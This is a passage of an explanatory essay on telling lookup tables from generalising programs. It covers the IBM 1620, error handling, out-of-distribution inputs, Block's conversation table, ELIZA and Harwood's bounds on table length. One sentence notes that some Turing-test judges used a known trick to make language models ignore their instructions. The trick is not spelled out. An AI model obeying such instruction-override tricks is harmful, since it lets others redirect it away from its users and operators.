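# Errors or sensible answers on unexpected input: telling a lookup table from a system that has learned

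## What a system can do with an input nobody planned for

Two computer systems may give the same output for every input anyone has tried and still work in quite different ways. One may look up each input in a stored list of inputs and outputs, while the other may compute the output. As long as users keep to familiar inputs, nobody can tell from outside which system is which. An unfamiliar input seems to distinguish them, because the first system has no entry for it and returns an error, while the second still gives a sensible answer. Philosophers of mind, machine learning researchers, and engineers of air traffic software and driverless cars ask whether this difference in behaviour reveals the difference in mechanism, and how far anyone can then rely on either system.

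A mathematical function is a set of ordered pairs, each made of an input and its output. The inputs form its domain. This definition does not specify how to get from input to output. *Behavior versus structure*, a short essay on the theory of AI, gives the example of x + x and 2x, which are one function but two procedures. A lookup table is a procedure that stores input-output pairs, searches them for the input and returns the matching output. A generalising program has a fixed length and computes the right output for inputs it does not store. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an essay from the same line of research, applies a stricter standard, under which a system is "actually calculating the function" only if it contains a finite program that returns the right output for every possible input. In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in a system's training or testing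 data.

### Adding from a table

A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 rows, and one that goes up to 9,999 has 100 million. The method children learn at school can add numbers of any length using only the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying.

So the school method contains a small table too. The first model of IBM's 1620 computer had no adding circuit and added in just this way. Columbia University's *The IBM 1620 Data Processing System* records its nickname, CADET, for "Can't Add Doesn't Even Try". According to the manual (IBM, 1965), the machine kept the sums of all 100 pairs of digits at memory positions 300 to 399, with a mark on every sum that produced a carry. To add 52 to 185, it joined the last digits, 5 and 2, into the address 352 and found a 7 there. The digits 8 and 5 led to address 385, which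 held a 3 marked with a carry. The remaining 1 and the carry led to 311, which held a 2, so the sum was 237. The manual warned programmers that altering the tables would produce wrong results. One student recalls on Columbia's page that loading corrupted tables to ruin a friend's program was a common stunt.

The 1620 therefore can't be classified just by asking whether it contains a lookup table. The classification depends on whether the table has a row for each whole question or only for the pieces from which a rule assembles the answer. The discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the same distinction. There, a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square still counts as computing the function, because its length stays fixed and it is right for every input.

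### Two inputs, four systems

An input that nobody stored in such a system can be valid or invalid. "1000 + 1" lies just beyond the million-row table but has a right answer, 1001, so it is an unseen valid input. "12 + cat" is an invalid input because it has no right answer, and the system should return an error. Other invalid inputs can look less odd. In *Code robustness*, part of a programming course at Imperial College London, Wang separates inputs of the wrong type, such as a word where a number belongs, from inputs of the right type with an impossible value, such as a zero that the program has to divide by.

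The table below compares four systems. The percentages assume that the valid inputs are whole numbers too large for the million-row table, that the invalid ones have a word in place of a number, and that memory does not run out.

| System | "1000 + 1" | "12 + cat" | Unseen valid inputs answered correctly | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table that reports a missing row | error: no such row | error: no such row | 0% | 100% |
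| Table that returns the nearest row | 1000 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Adder that does not check its input | 1001 | 434175 | 100% | 0% |
| Adder that checks its input | 1001 | error: "cat" is not a number | 100% | 100% |

The first two systems hold the same million rows and differ only in what happens when the search fails. The nearest-row table uses 999 in place of 1000 and returns the sum of 999 and 1. If its programmer has it read any word as 0, it returns 12 for the second input. Excel users choose between the same two policies when they search a table with the VLOOKUP formula. According to Microsoft's help page *VLOOKUP function*, Excel requires an exact match if the formula's last setting is FALSE, and shows the error #N/A if there is none. The default is TRUE, which makes Excel take the closest value instead.

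Some lookup tables neither report an error nor give a sensible answer. The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code, describes a table meant to convert the numbers 0 to 999 into text but with no rows for 990 to 999. For those numbers, the code reads past the end of the table. The program usually crashes, but it may return whatever bytes are stored there. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* mentions another design, in which positions past the end wrap around to the beginning. A table of sums like this could treat 1000 as 0 and give 1 for "1000 + 1".

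The strange figure in the third row comes from the 1620's letter codes. The machine represented each letter by two digits, with 43 for C, 41 for A and 63 for T. A program that marked the word CAT as a number and added 12 would have obtained 434175, which prints as CA5.

### Why one error proves little

The strict table and the careful adder both always return an error for "12 + cat", so this test alone doesn't make either system more likely than the other. A missing error is no better as a sign of understanding, because neither the nearest-row table nor the careless adder returns one.

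An error on "1000 + 1" is more informative, but a system that follows the school method of addition can also fail on a valid input. The 1620, for example, wrote each sum over one of the two numbers. If a program added 1 to 999 in a space of three digits, there was no room for the final carry, so the machine dropped it, left 000 in memory and turned on a warning indicator.

A right answer does not settle the matter either. An output of 1001 rules out this particular table, but a table that runs to 1000 instead of 999 needs only 2,001 more rows. A system can also fail on long numbers without being a table of whole sums. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) built a small program for binary addition that works on numbers up to three digits long but stops too early on longer ones. On every pair of numbers in the short range, it matches a correct program in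 each symbol it reads and writes as well as in the result, so testing all of those pairs cannot expose the fault. It needs 14 internal states, while the correct program needs 11.

There is no general way to find a length up to which testing is enough. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take any two programs of the kind they study and return a length such that, if the programs agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. The proof relies on the halting problem: no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program will ever stop. For a particular pair of programs, a proof may still be possible, but it has to draw on how the programs work inside.

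### Two rates instead of one

Two measures taken over many inputs are more informative than any single trial: the share of unseen valid inputs that a system answers correctly, and the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. Each is easy to maximise alone. For example, a program that rejects everything will reject every invalid input. The first measures generalisation, and the second is part of what software engineers call robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when inputs are invalid or conditions are bad.

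Machine-learning researchers encounter the same distinction in out-of-distribution inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some apply the term only to samples from classes that were absent from training, while others also apply it to familiar classes in a new style or setting. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the usual names: covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, and semantic shift, which brings in new classes. For a program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats, a dog in thick fog is an example of covariate shift, since "dog" is still the correct label. A horse is an example of semantic shift because neither label is correct.

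In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) objected that tests of detectors for unfamiliar input either left out altered images of familiar classes, such as dogs in fog, or counted them as inputs to reject, which contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. They asked for systems that tolerate covariate shift (a familiar class that looks different) and detect semantic shift (a new class). This is hard to do. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detection algorithms and found that they could not reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of the altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Counting only rejections would treat both as successes.

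The first rate also depends on how far the test inputs are from the familiar ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave language models a step-by-step rule for addition and 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B (2025) got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B (2024) fell from 82% to 0%. The strict table would have scored 0% at both lengths, and either adder 100%. The researchers also asked for every intermediate step, and only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct run through the rule. Qwen must have reached the other 66 in some other way, or made slips that didn't affect the sum.

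### The range of responses

Rejection and a right answer are only two of the things that can happen when an unexpected input arrives:

- The system gives the right answer, as both adders do with 1001.
- It returns an explicit error, an output that openly marks the input as one it did not handle. When a language model declines to answer because it is unsure or because no answer exists, researchers speak of abstention.
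- It uses a fallback, which is whatever it does when no specific rule applies: a stock reply, a simpler method, a call for human help.
- It reduces its service. A spreadsheet with one bad cell can still add up the other columns. Engineers call this graceful degradation if the rest goes on working safely, and Britain's air traffic service had to attempt it in August 2023, when staff processed flight plans by hand.
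- It gives a confident wrong answer, such as 434175. This is a silent failure, since nothing in the output shows that anything went wrong.
- It crashes.

Which of these is best depends on the job. Returning the nearest row gives wrong answers for addition, but it works well for finding a discount that starts at 100 items and applies equally to an order of 130. *On the choice between “error” and “do something reasonable” in design*, a set of notes for students of programming languages, recommends an error when the input breaks a contract the function relies on. When the function cannot determine whether a missing entry is a real fault, the notes suggest returning a distinct value for "nothing found" and leaving the decision to the part of the program that called the function. Programmers who use the language Erlang often deliberately let a small process crash on a bad input and have another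 process restart it.

### Unexpected by whom

An input nobody planned for may be one the designer did not think of, one absent from the training data, or one outside the specification, which states the inputs a system has to handle. An input can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The programmer of the faulty text table left out the numbers from 990 to 999, which were within the range it had to cover. "12 + cat" falls outside any specification for addition, but whoever wrote the careful adder foresaw it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the only samples unambiguously inside the training distribution are the training samples themselves, so anyone who tests a system on unfamiliar data has to decide how much the data must differ from those samples.

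Whether "1000 + 1" is valid also depends on the specification. If a device only has to add numbers up to 999, the million-row table covers every valid input. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* accepts that the distinction hardly matters in such a case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the small example of addition on a five-hour clock, which has 25 possible pairs. A table that stores three of them has no answer for 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1, but a table with all 25 would do as well as the rule.

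The philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein sets out an older, underlying puzzle about what makes an answer to a new question right at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) retells it. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. The sceptic denies that any fact about the person settles which one they meant, even a rule they had in mind, because that rule could be reinterpreted in the same way.

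Barman and colleagues apply the argument to tests of language models. A held-out test, which uses inputs that the developers kept from the system, only adds more cases to a finite record, and some quus-like function will always fit the longer record too. They therefore chose tasks such as arithmetic, where one can state the intended rule independently of anything the system has done. That rule justifies marking 1001 as right and 5 as wrong. Ordinary conversation has no such rule, so a person has to judge whether a reply makes sense.

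## Block's table of every conversation, and ELIZA's stock replies

René Descartes also expected conversation to expose a machine. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine shaped like a human body and allowed that its maker might get it to utter words. It could ask what people wanted when they touched it in one place, and cry out that they were hurting it when they touched it in another. But he held that it could not arrange words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it. He argued that reason serves in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanism needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it impossible in practice to fit enough arrangements into one machine, so a questioner could expose it by saying something its maker had not provided for.

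Alan Turing proposed a test of the same kind in 1950, though he expected machines to pass it one day. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* connects the two proposals with the point that if people know something is a machine, and it still gives a meaningful answer to whatever they say, they have evidence that machines can think.

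### A row for everything a judge can type

Descartes's objection depends on the maker needing too many arrangements. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set that limit aside and observed that a machine could in principle hold "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". They wrote that such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting the usual idea of it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes the passage as the first sketch of an argument that the philosopher Ned Block later worked out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

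Block limits the conversation to one hour. A typist can produce only so many different strings of sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, whatever the other party types. Block suggests they imagine how a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would reply. They record the chosen conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

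A second version saves space by storing a tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Both versions look up the whole conversation so far, not just the latest remark. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the example of a judge who says his name is Pradeep and later asks for it. The machine has a separate branch for every name anyone could type, such as "Pradeep" or "Michio", with the right answer written out in each, so it doesn't need to store the name during the conversation.

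Within the hour, then, no input is unexpected. A riddle that nobody has ever asked is already on the tape, and so is a line of random keystrokes, each followed by something a sensible person might say. Block notes that a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense". The million-row table of sums had no row for 1000 + 1, but this table has a row for every unseen valid input and every invalid one. It would do perfectly on both kinds, so testing it with novel inputs cannot show that it is a lookup table.

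Block meant the example as an objection to defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". His machine has that capacity but, in his view, has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man responds superbly to positions he has never seen, but the skill is theirs. Unlike the grandmasters, the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

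### News, timing and the sixty-first minute

A judge might ask about last week's news, which the programmers could not have known. Block answered that a person can be intelligent and ignorant of current events. The programmers could store the replies of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could do the much harder job of rebuilding the table from time to time. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, mentions Savova and Peshkin's objection that the right entries depend on the natural, social and cultural surroundings, so nobody can settle them in advance. This is a problem for a table that has to pass as a well-informed neighbour. It matters less for the castaway, whose table lacks the news but still has a row for the judge's question. The table also contains every sentence that could report the event, so if the judge explains what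 happened, later replies can take the explanation into account.

The speed of the replies could also expose the machine. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so his version of the table stores a delay with every character. He also forbids judges to compare notes. Two judges who typed the same remarks to a table with one reply per remark would get the same answers word for word. Identical answers would not distinguish a table from other programs, however, because any deterministic program repeats itself if it is reset to its starting state.

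A table built for an hour-long test still has no row for anything the judge types in the sixty-first minute, even "Good morning". Some critics therefore wanted judges to choose the length of the test at random, so that the programmers could not prepare for it. Block replied that people have an upper limit too, since few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. The critics can answer that a person stops because of death, boredom or a full memory, and that the same mental mechanisms could carry on if these were removed. Block "cheerfully" granted this, but argued that anyone who says it is describing mechanisms and has given up trying to define intelligence by behaviour alone.

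Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects to the conclusion on different grounds. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processing, shows this.

### How large the table would be

Three thousand characters make roughly 600 words, or three minutes of talk at a natural speed. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10⁴²⁹⁴. Most are gibberish, but a complete table needs replies to those too. Other estimates restrict what the judge may say, including one from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who discussed the table in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). GLUT stands for "giant lookup table".

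| Estimate | What the table has to cover | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 20 remarks of 10 words each, from a vocabulary of 850 words | 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries |
| Block | 100 meaningful sentences of 20 words each | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings |
| Letters and spaces only | 3,000 characters | 10⁴²⁹⁴ strings |
| McDermott | 50 exchanges, with up to 500 characters from the judge each time | about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes |

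McDermott first counted every 500-character string that a judge could type with the 95 usual characters, and got 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸. He then allowed only remarks built mainly from the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation, which left 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. (Fifty turns with 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks each make 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ sequences, somewhat more than the total he gives.) The Planck length is the scale below which distance has no clear meaning in current physics. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, so even with one reply in each, it could not hold the replies to the judge's first remark.

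Block knew that his table was too big to build, but he was attacking a definition, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Even so, he suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head.

### Turning the size into a test

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but asks what a judge may conclude in a universe of limited size. He bases his answer on the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by issuing random challenges, and the chance of error shrinks with each round.

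Suppose a judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones, and a system replies sensibly in at least three quarters of those drawn. Shieber calculates that a system able to handle fewer than half of all conversations would do this well on k of them with probability below e^(−k/16). With 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The judge can therefore infer something from the sample about conversations that never took place. A lookup table needs little space to cover the sample, but the space it needs to cover half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

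Shieber estimated how much the universe could store by assuming a generous size for it and allowing one bit for each of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful. He rounded the result up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a table that filled the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as he estimated, the table would run out within five minutes.

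In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber tightened the limit. A store the size of the universe could hold enough for a 36.6-second test, but signals would take billions of years to cross it. The machine has to fetch its answers before the test ends, which restricts it to a radius of about 13 light-seconds and a test of 26.9 seconds. Research on gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds. This limit applies however finely matter divides, so it also answers Block's point about infinitely divisible matter. With a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the test could last 5.6 seconds.

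This is Descartes's argument with numbers added. No machine can hold enough arrangements, so some ordinary remark will have no row in the table. A limit on the length of the program would also rule out the table. Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast contain a reply to machines like Block's, based on the practical limits of storage.

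The weak point is the assumption that questions are drawn at random. Real judges say hello and ask about the weather, and a builder who can guess their questions needs far fewer rows in the table. Shieber describes the extreme case, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program can handle. Its transcript looks like one from an honest test. Only someone who chose the questions and knows that the builder could not foresee them can learn anything from the replies.

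### The price of a row and the price of a rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), points out that each extra remark multiplies the number of rows, so the table needs resources exponential in the length of the conversation. Because such a table is possible in principle, a sceptic cannot claim that no program could pass a Turing test of fixed length. The sceptic has to claim instead that every program able to pass would be exponentially inefficient in time, memory or length, and that the table is essentially the best anyone can do. The corresponding claim about addition is false, because each extra digit in the two numbers makes a table of sums a hundred times larger but adds only one step to the school method. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) retells Aaronson's argument and describes the table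 as using memory in place of almost all computing.

One could therefore amend the definition to say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block had heard this proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in 1978 and had two replies. First, the amendment places a condition on a system's internal workings, so accepting it means conceding his main point. Second, the amendment is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human brains may not qualify. Shieber answers the first reply by arguing that a judge can test for the condition from outside, given the limits of physics. He claims to have shown only that Block's machine is no reason to doubt that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

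Levesque illustrates the contrast between rows and rules by adapting the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Levesque replaces Chinese with arithmetic. A person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum of each list. The person uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on, and finally copies out the sum printed there without doing any addition. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to store. A partial book with 10²⁰ entries could return an explicit error, "unknown", for every other list. It would almost always return that error, because the chance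 that it contains a random list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, much like the one in the memory of the IBM 1620, and four short procedures. The first looks up two digits in the table. The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third adds up a column of twenty digits, and the fourth goes through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque argues that somebody who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He grants that a third book might reach the sums by some more devious route. Correct answers to unfamiliar lists therefore rule out Book A, because no one could own it, but do not by themselves establish that the person is using Book B.

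### Where the table came from

McDermott defends the table against the charge of stupidity. He sets three rules for the discussion. The table must be exhaustive, with no tricks to shorten it. Nobody may produce it by having thinking beings act out every conversation. And nobody may rule out that a computer program could model a human mind, leaving conscious experience aside.

The second rule excludes Block's own team of programmers. McDermott imagines actors who prepare replies to every possible next remark while the judge is typing. The judge is plainly talking to the actors, with a short delay. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to them if they prepare two remarks ahead, or three, or the whole hour.

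He then offers another way to make the table. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha by repeatedly reading a remark, working out a reply from its stored beliefs and updating those beliefs. Programmers often speed up such a loop by "unrolling" it, or writing out the repeated step several times. In one hour the loop can run only a limited number of times, and there are a finite number of possible remarks. An automatic procedure could therefore write out a separate instruction for every possible first remark, then for every second remark after each of these, and so on, and replace each calculation with its result. The final program would contain only instructions to print a certain reply if the judge has typed certain remarks, which is Block's table. No step changes the program's behaviour. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, if the original was.

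Although each step is small, the last version differs from the original program. The original works out its reply after the judge has typed, while the last version only searches for a reply that somebody worked out beforehand. Block's standard requires a certain richness in the processing, so the search fails it, however good the earlier work was. McDermott's second rule also raises a question about his own method, because if a table of actors' replies is a recording of the actors, a table of a model's replies may be a recording of the model.

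Yudkowsky, who writes about consciousness and not intelligence, takes that view. A table that behaves just like a certain human being is extremely improbable, so one has to ask where it came from. The obvious way to make one is to simulate the person's brain on every possible input and record the results. Such a table can talk about consciousness for the same reason a mobile phone can, which is that someone conscious is, or was, at the other end. Yudkowsky thinks that a table produced by pure chance would not be conscious. Block likewise holds that a table created by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent than one written by programmers, since both do only the most elementary processing.

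The three disagree about whether there is a mind in the table, in its history or in neither. No question a judge could type within the hour would help them decide, because every version gives the same replies.

### ELIZA

Block briefly considered a smaller machine. Most people get bored in a long test, misread sentences and ramble, so a program that only had to match them might combine a modest number of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks". McDermott's first rule forbids this, and he doubts that the tricks would reduce 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ by much. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already described a program that used such tricks in *ELIZA* in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist.

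ELIZA searches each remark for ranked keywords. In Block's example, "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" ranks above "everybody", so the program may answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Each keyword comes with patterns that cut the sentence into pieces and templates that reassemble the pieces into a reply. Weizenbaum gives the example "It seems that you hate me". One pattern for the keyword "you" looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template puts the third piece between "What makes you think I" and "you", which produces the reply "What makes you think I hate you".

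Like the 1620, ELIZA uses a procedure to combine small stored lists, rather than looking up whole remarks in a table, so it can reply to any number of sentences that Weizenbaum never thought of. "You admire me" works as well as the original example. So does "You flurb me", which produces "What makes you think I flurb you". The program copies the made-up verb into its answer without checking that it means anything, much as the careless adder turned CAT into a number.

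Suppose somebody types "1000 plus 1". No keyword in the script matches. If the person said "My boyfriend made me come here" earlier, ELIZA can ask whether the new remark is connected with the boyfriend. Otherwise it gives the next of the four stock replies in Weizenbaum's script, which include "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully". ELIZA treats the invalid input "12 plus cat" the same way, because it has no row for either input.

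"I am not sure I understand you fully" is close to an explicit error message, but "Please go on" hides the failure, since a person who had followed every word might say it too. Weizenbaum chose a psychotherapist because one can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. In a shop or an examination, answering "1000 plus 1" with "Please go on" would expose the program at once. Even for a psychotherapist, stock replies work only for a while, because they repeat. If the program has four, uses them in turn and has no earlier remark to return to, the fifth remark without a keyword brings back the first reply. Block reports that ELIZA was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations, and that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

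Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since revived debate over the Turing test. In *Large Language models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models do not think. He observed that non-experts tended to accept the second claim and experts tended to reject it. If Block's argument is sound, the first claim is false.

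Soon afterwards, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment with ELIZA as a baseline. Participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its tests when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama-3.1-405B in 56% with the same instructions. They chose ELIZA in 23% and GPT-4o, without a persona, in 21%.

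The last two scores are almost equal, although GPT-4o can add 1000 and 1 and ELIZA cannot. Participants were judging who seemed human, and a correct answer does little to show that. Many spent the five minutes on small talk, where a stock reply can be good enough. Across all the systems, the most accurate judges were those who said something strange or tried a known trick for making language models ignore their instructions.

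## Telling a table from a program when only its length is known

Shieber's judge can exclude Block's table of conversations because the table would not fit in the universe. A tester who knows the length of a program can exclude much smaller tables in the same way. Suppose a black box takes in strings and returns strings, and every output so far has matched some function f. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood asks whether the box must be calculating f. The tester can't tell from inputs and outputs alone, however many they collect, because somebody could have written those pairs into a table.

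A program's length can help a tester rule out a lookup table. A generalising program stays the same length however many inputs the tester tries, but each success raises the minimum length of a table that could match the results. Once that minimum exceeds the length of the program being tested, the program is not a lookup table.

### The shortest possible table

A table of x + 1 for a hundred numbers of a billion bits each takes 200 billion bits when written out in full. Harwood allows the table to be far shorter. It may hold short codewords, while another part of the program translates strings into codewords and back. The program still counts as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input-output pair and searches through them. To find a minimum length, Harwood leaves out the translating and searching parts and considers only how short the codewords can be.

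The codewords stand one after another without separators, so the program has to be able to tell where each one ends. By the Kraft–McMillan inequality, this is possible only if the lengths lᵢ of the codewords satisfy

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

A one-bit codeword uses half of this budget and a two-bit codeword uses a quarter, so giving one entry a short codeword means giving others longer ones.

Let the table have N cells, counting inputs and outputs together, and let entry i fill nᵢ of them. The length to minimise is Σ nᵢlᵢ, and the shortest table spends the whole budget. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint, give nᵢ = λ ln 2 · 2^(−lᵢ) for every entry, with the same unknown λ each time. Adding these equations up gives N = λ ln 2, because the nᵢ sum to N and the budget sums to 1. Therefore 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/N, the best length for entry i is log₂(N/nᵢ), and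 the shortest table has length

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ).

A table with two rows, a → x and b → x, has four entries, two of which are x. The formula gives x one bit and a and b two bits each. If x is coded as 0, a as 10 and b as 11, the table becomes 100110, which is six bits long. If all four entries were different, each would need two bits and the table would need eight. A table of N entries that all differ needs N log₂ N bits.

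Suppose the program in the box is 10,000 bits long and has given the right output for 502 inputs, and no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. A table of these pairs has 1,004 cells and needs at least 1,004 × log₂ 1,004 ≈ 10,011 bits, so the program is too short to be a table. With 501 pairs, the minimum would be about 9,989 bits, so the program could still be a table. Harwood's own example is a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. It would take about 31,500 correct outputs to rule out a table in that case.

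The bound sets a very low minimum length for a table. For the hundred numbers of a billion bits each, it is only 200 × log₂ 200 ≈ 1,529 bits, although a translator that had to print a hundred random strings of that length from short codewords would need to contain them in some form. A program shorter than the bound is certainly not a table of this kind, but a longer one may or may not be. As Harwood notes, a program shorter than the bound may still not compute f, but another function that agrees with f on the inputs tested.

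One commenter objected that the line between tables and other programs is arbitrary if tables may use compression. Harwood answered that one can still point to the row for a particular input in a compressed table, which is impossible in a program that calculates. The commenter also described a program that can check an answer but not work one out, so it tries every possible output until one passes. It has no rows and a fixed length, so under the bound it would count as a program that calculates, however slow it was.

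### Leaving out the inputs

Another commenter asked what the box does with an input outside the table. Harwood replied that he had assumed, without saying so, that the box returns an error or at least something other than f(x). The commenter's counterexample was the table that wraps around from its last row to its first, so that every input leads to some row. A hash function, a fixed rule for scrambling any string into a number within a set range, would do the same. Such a program never compares the input with anything, so it doesn't have to store the table's inputs.

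That removes half the cells. The table below gives the minimum lengths for 502 tested inputs, again excluding the parts of the program that search, scramble and translate.

| What the box stores | 502 different outputs | "Yes" for half the inputs, "no" for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 10,011 bits | 6,010 bits |
| Outputs only | 4,504 bits | 502 bits |

Only one of these four tables is too long to fit in a program of 10,000 bits. To rule out a table that stores only outputs, the tester needs about 1,000 different outputs instead of 502. If the outputs are yes or no, 10,000 correct answers may not be enough.

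Computer scientists have built stores that come close to these minimums. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) gives the example of a program that has to tell girls' names from boys' names in a fixed list and may return anything for other strings. The program scrambles a name into, say, four positions in a long row of bits and adds up the bits there. An even total means a girl's name and an odd total a boy's. To choose the bits, the builder treats them as unknowns and writes one equation for each name. With about 3.5% more bits than names, these equations almost always have a solution when the list is long. A list of 10,000 names therefore needs about 10,350 bits, and the names themselves aren't stored.

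This store is not a lookup table by Harwood's definition, because no part of it corresponds to the row for "Mary". It does not generalise either. Any string leads to four positions and gets an answer, but the answer for a name that was not on the list is no better than a coin toss. So a program can fall below Harwood's bound and still have only memorised its answers.

The outputs are harder to leave out. *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) gives nb bits as the general minimum for such a store to hold n outputs of b bits each, whatever happens to other inputs. The commenter therefore suggested counting distinct outputs, and Harwood agreed that their number sets the limit if one wants to rule out a table anywhere in the program. Harwood advises testers to choose inputs that should lead to many different outputs. Adding a thousand zeros to a string is a good function to test, since different strings always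 give different results. Squaring a number's last digit is a bad one, because ten stored outputs are enough for every number.

### What it costs to report a missing row

The store of names can't return an explicit error for an unfamiliar name because it doesn't record which names were on the list. Adding such a record takes more memory for every name.

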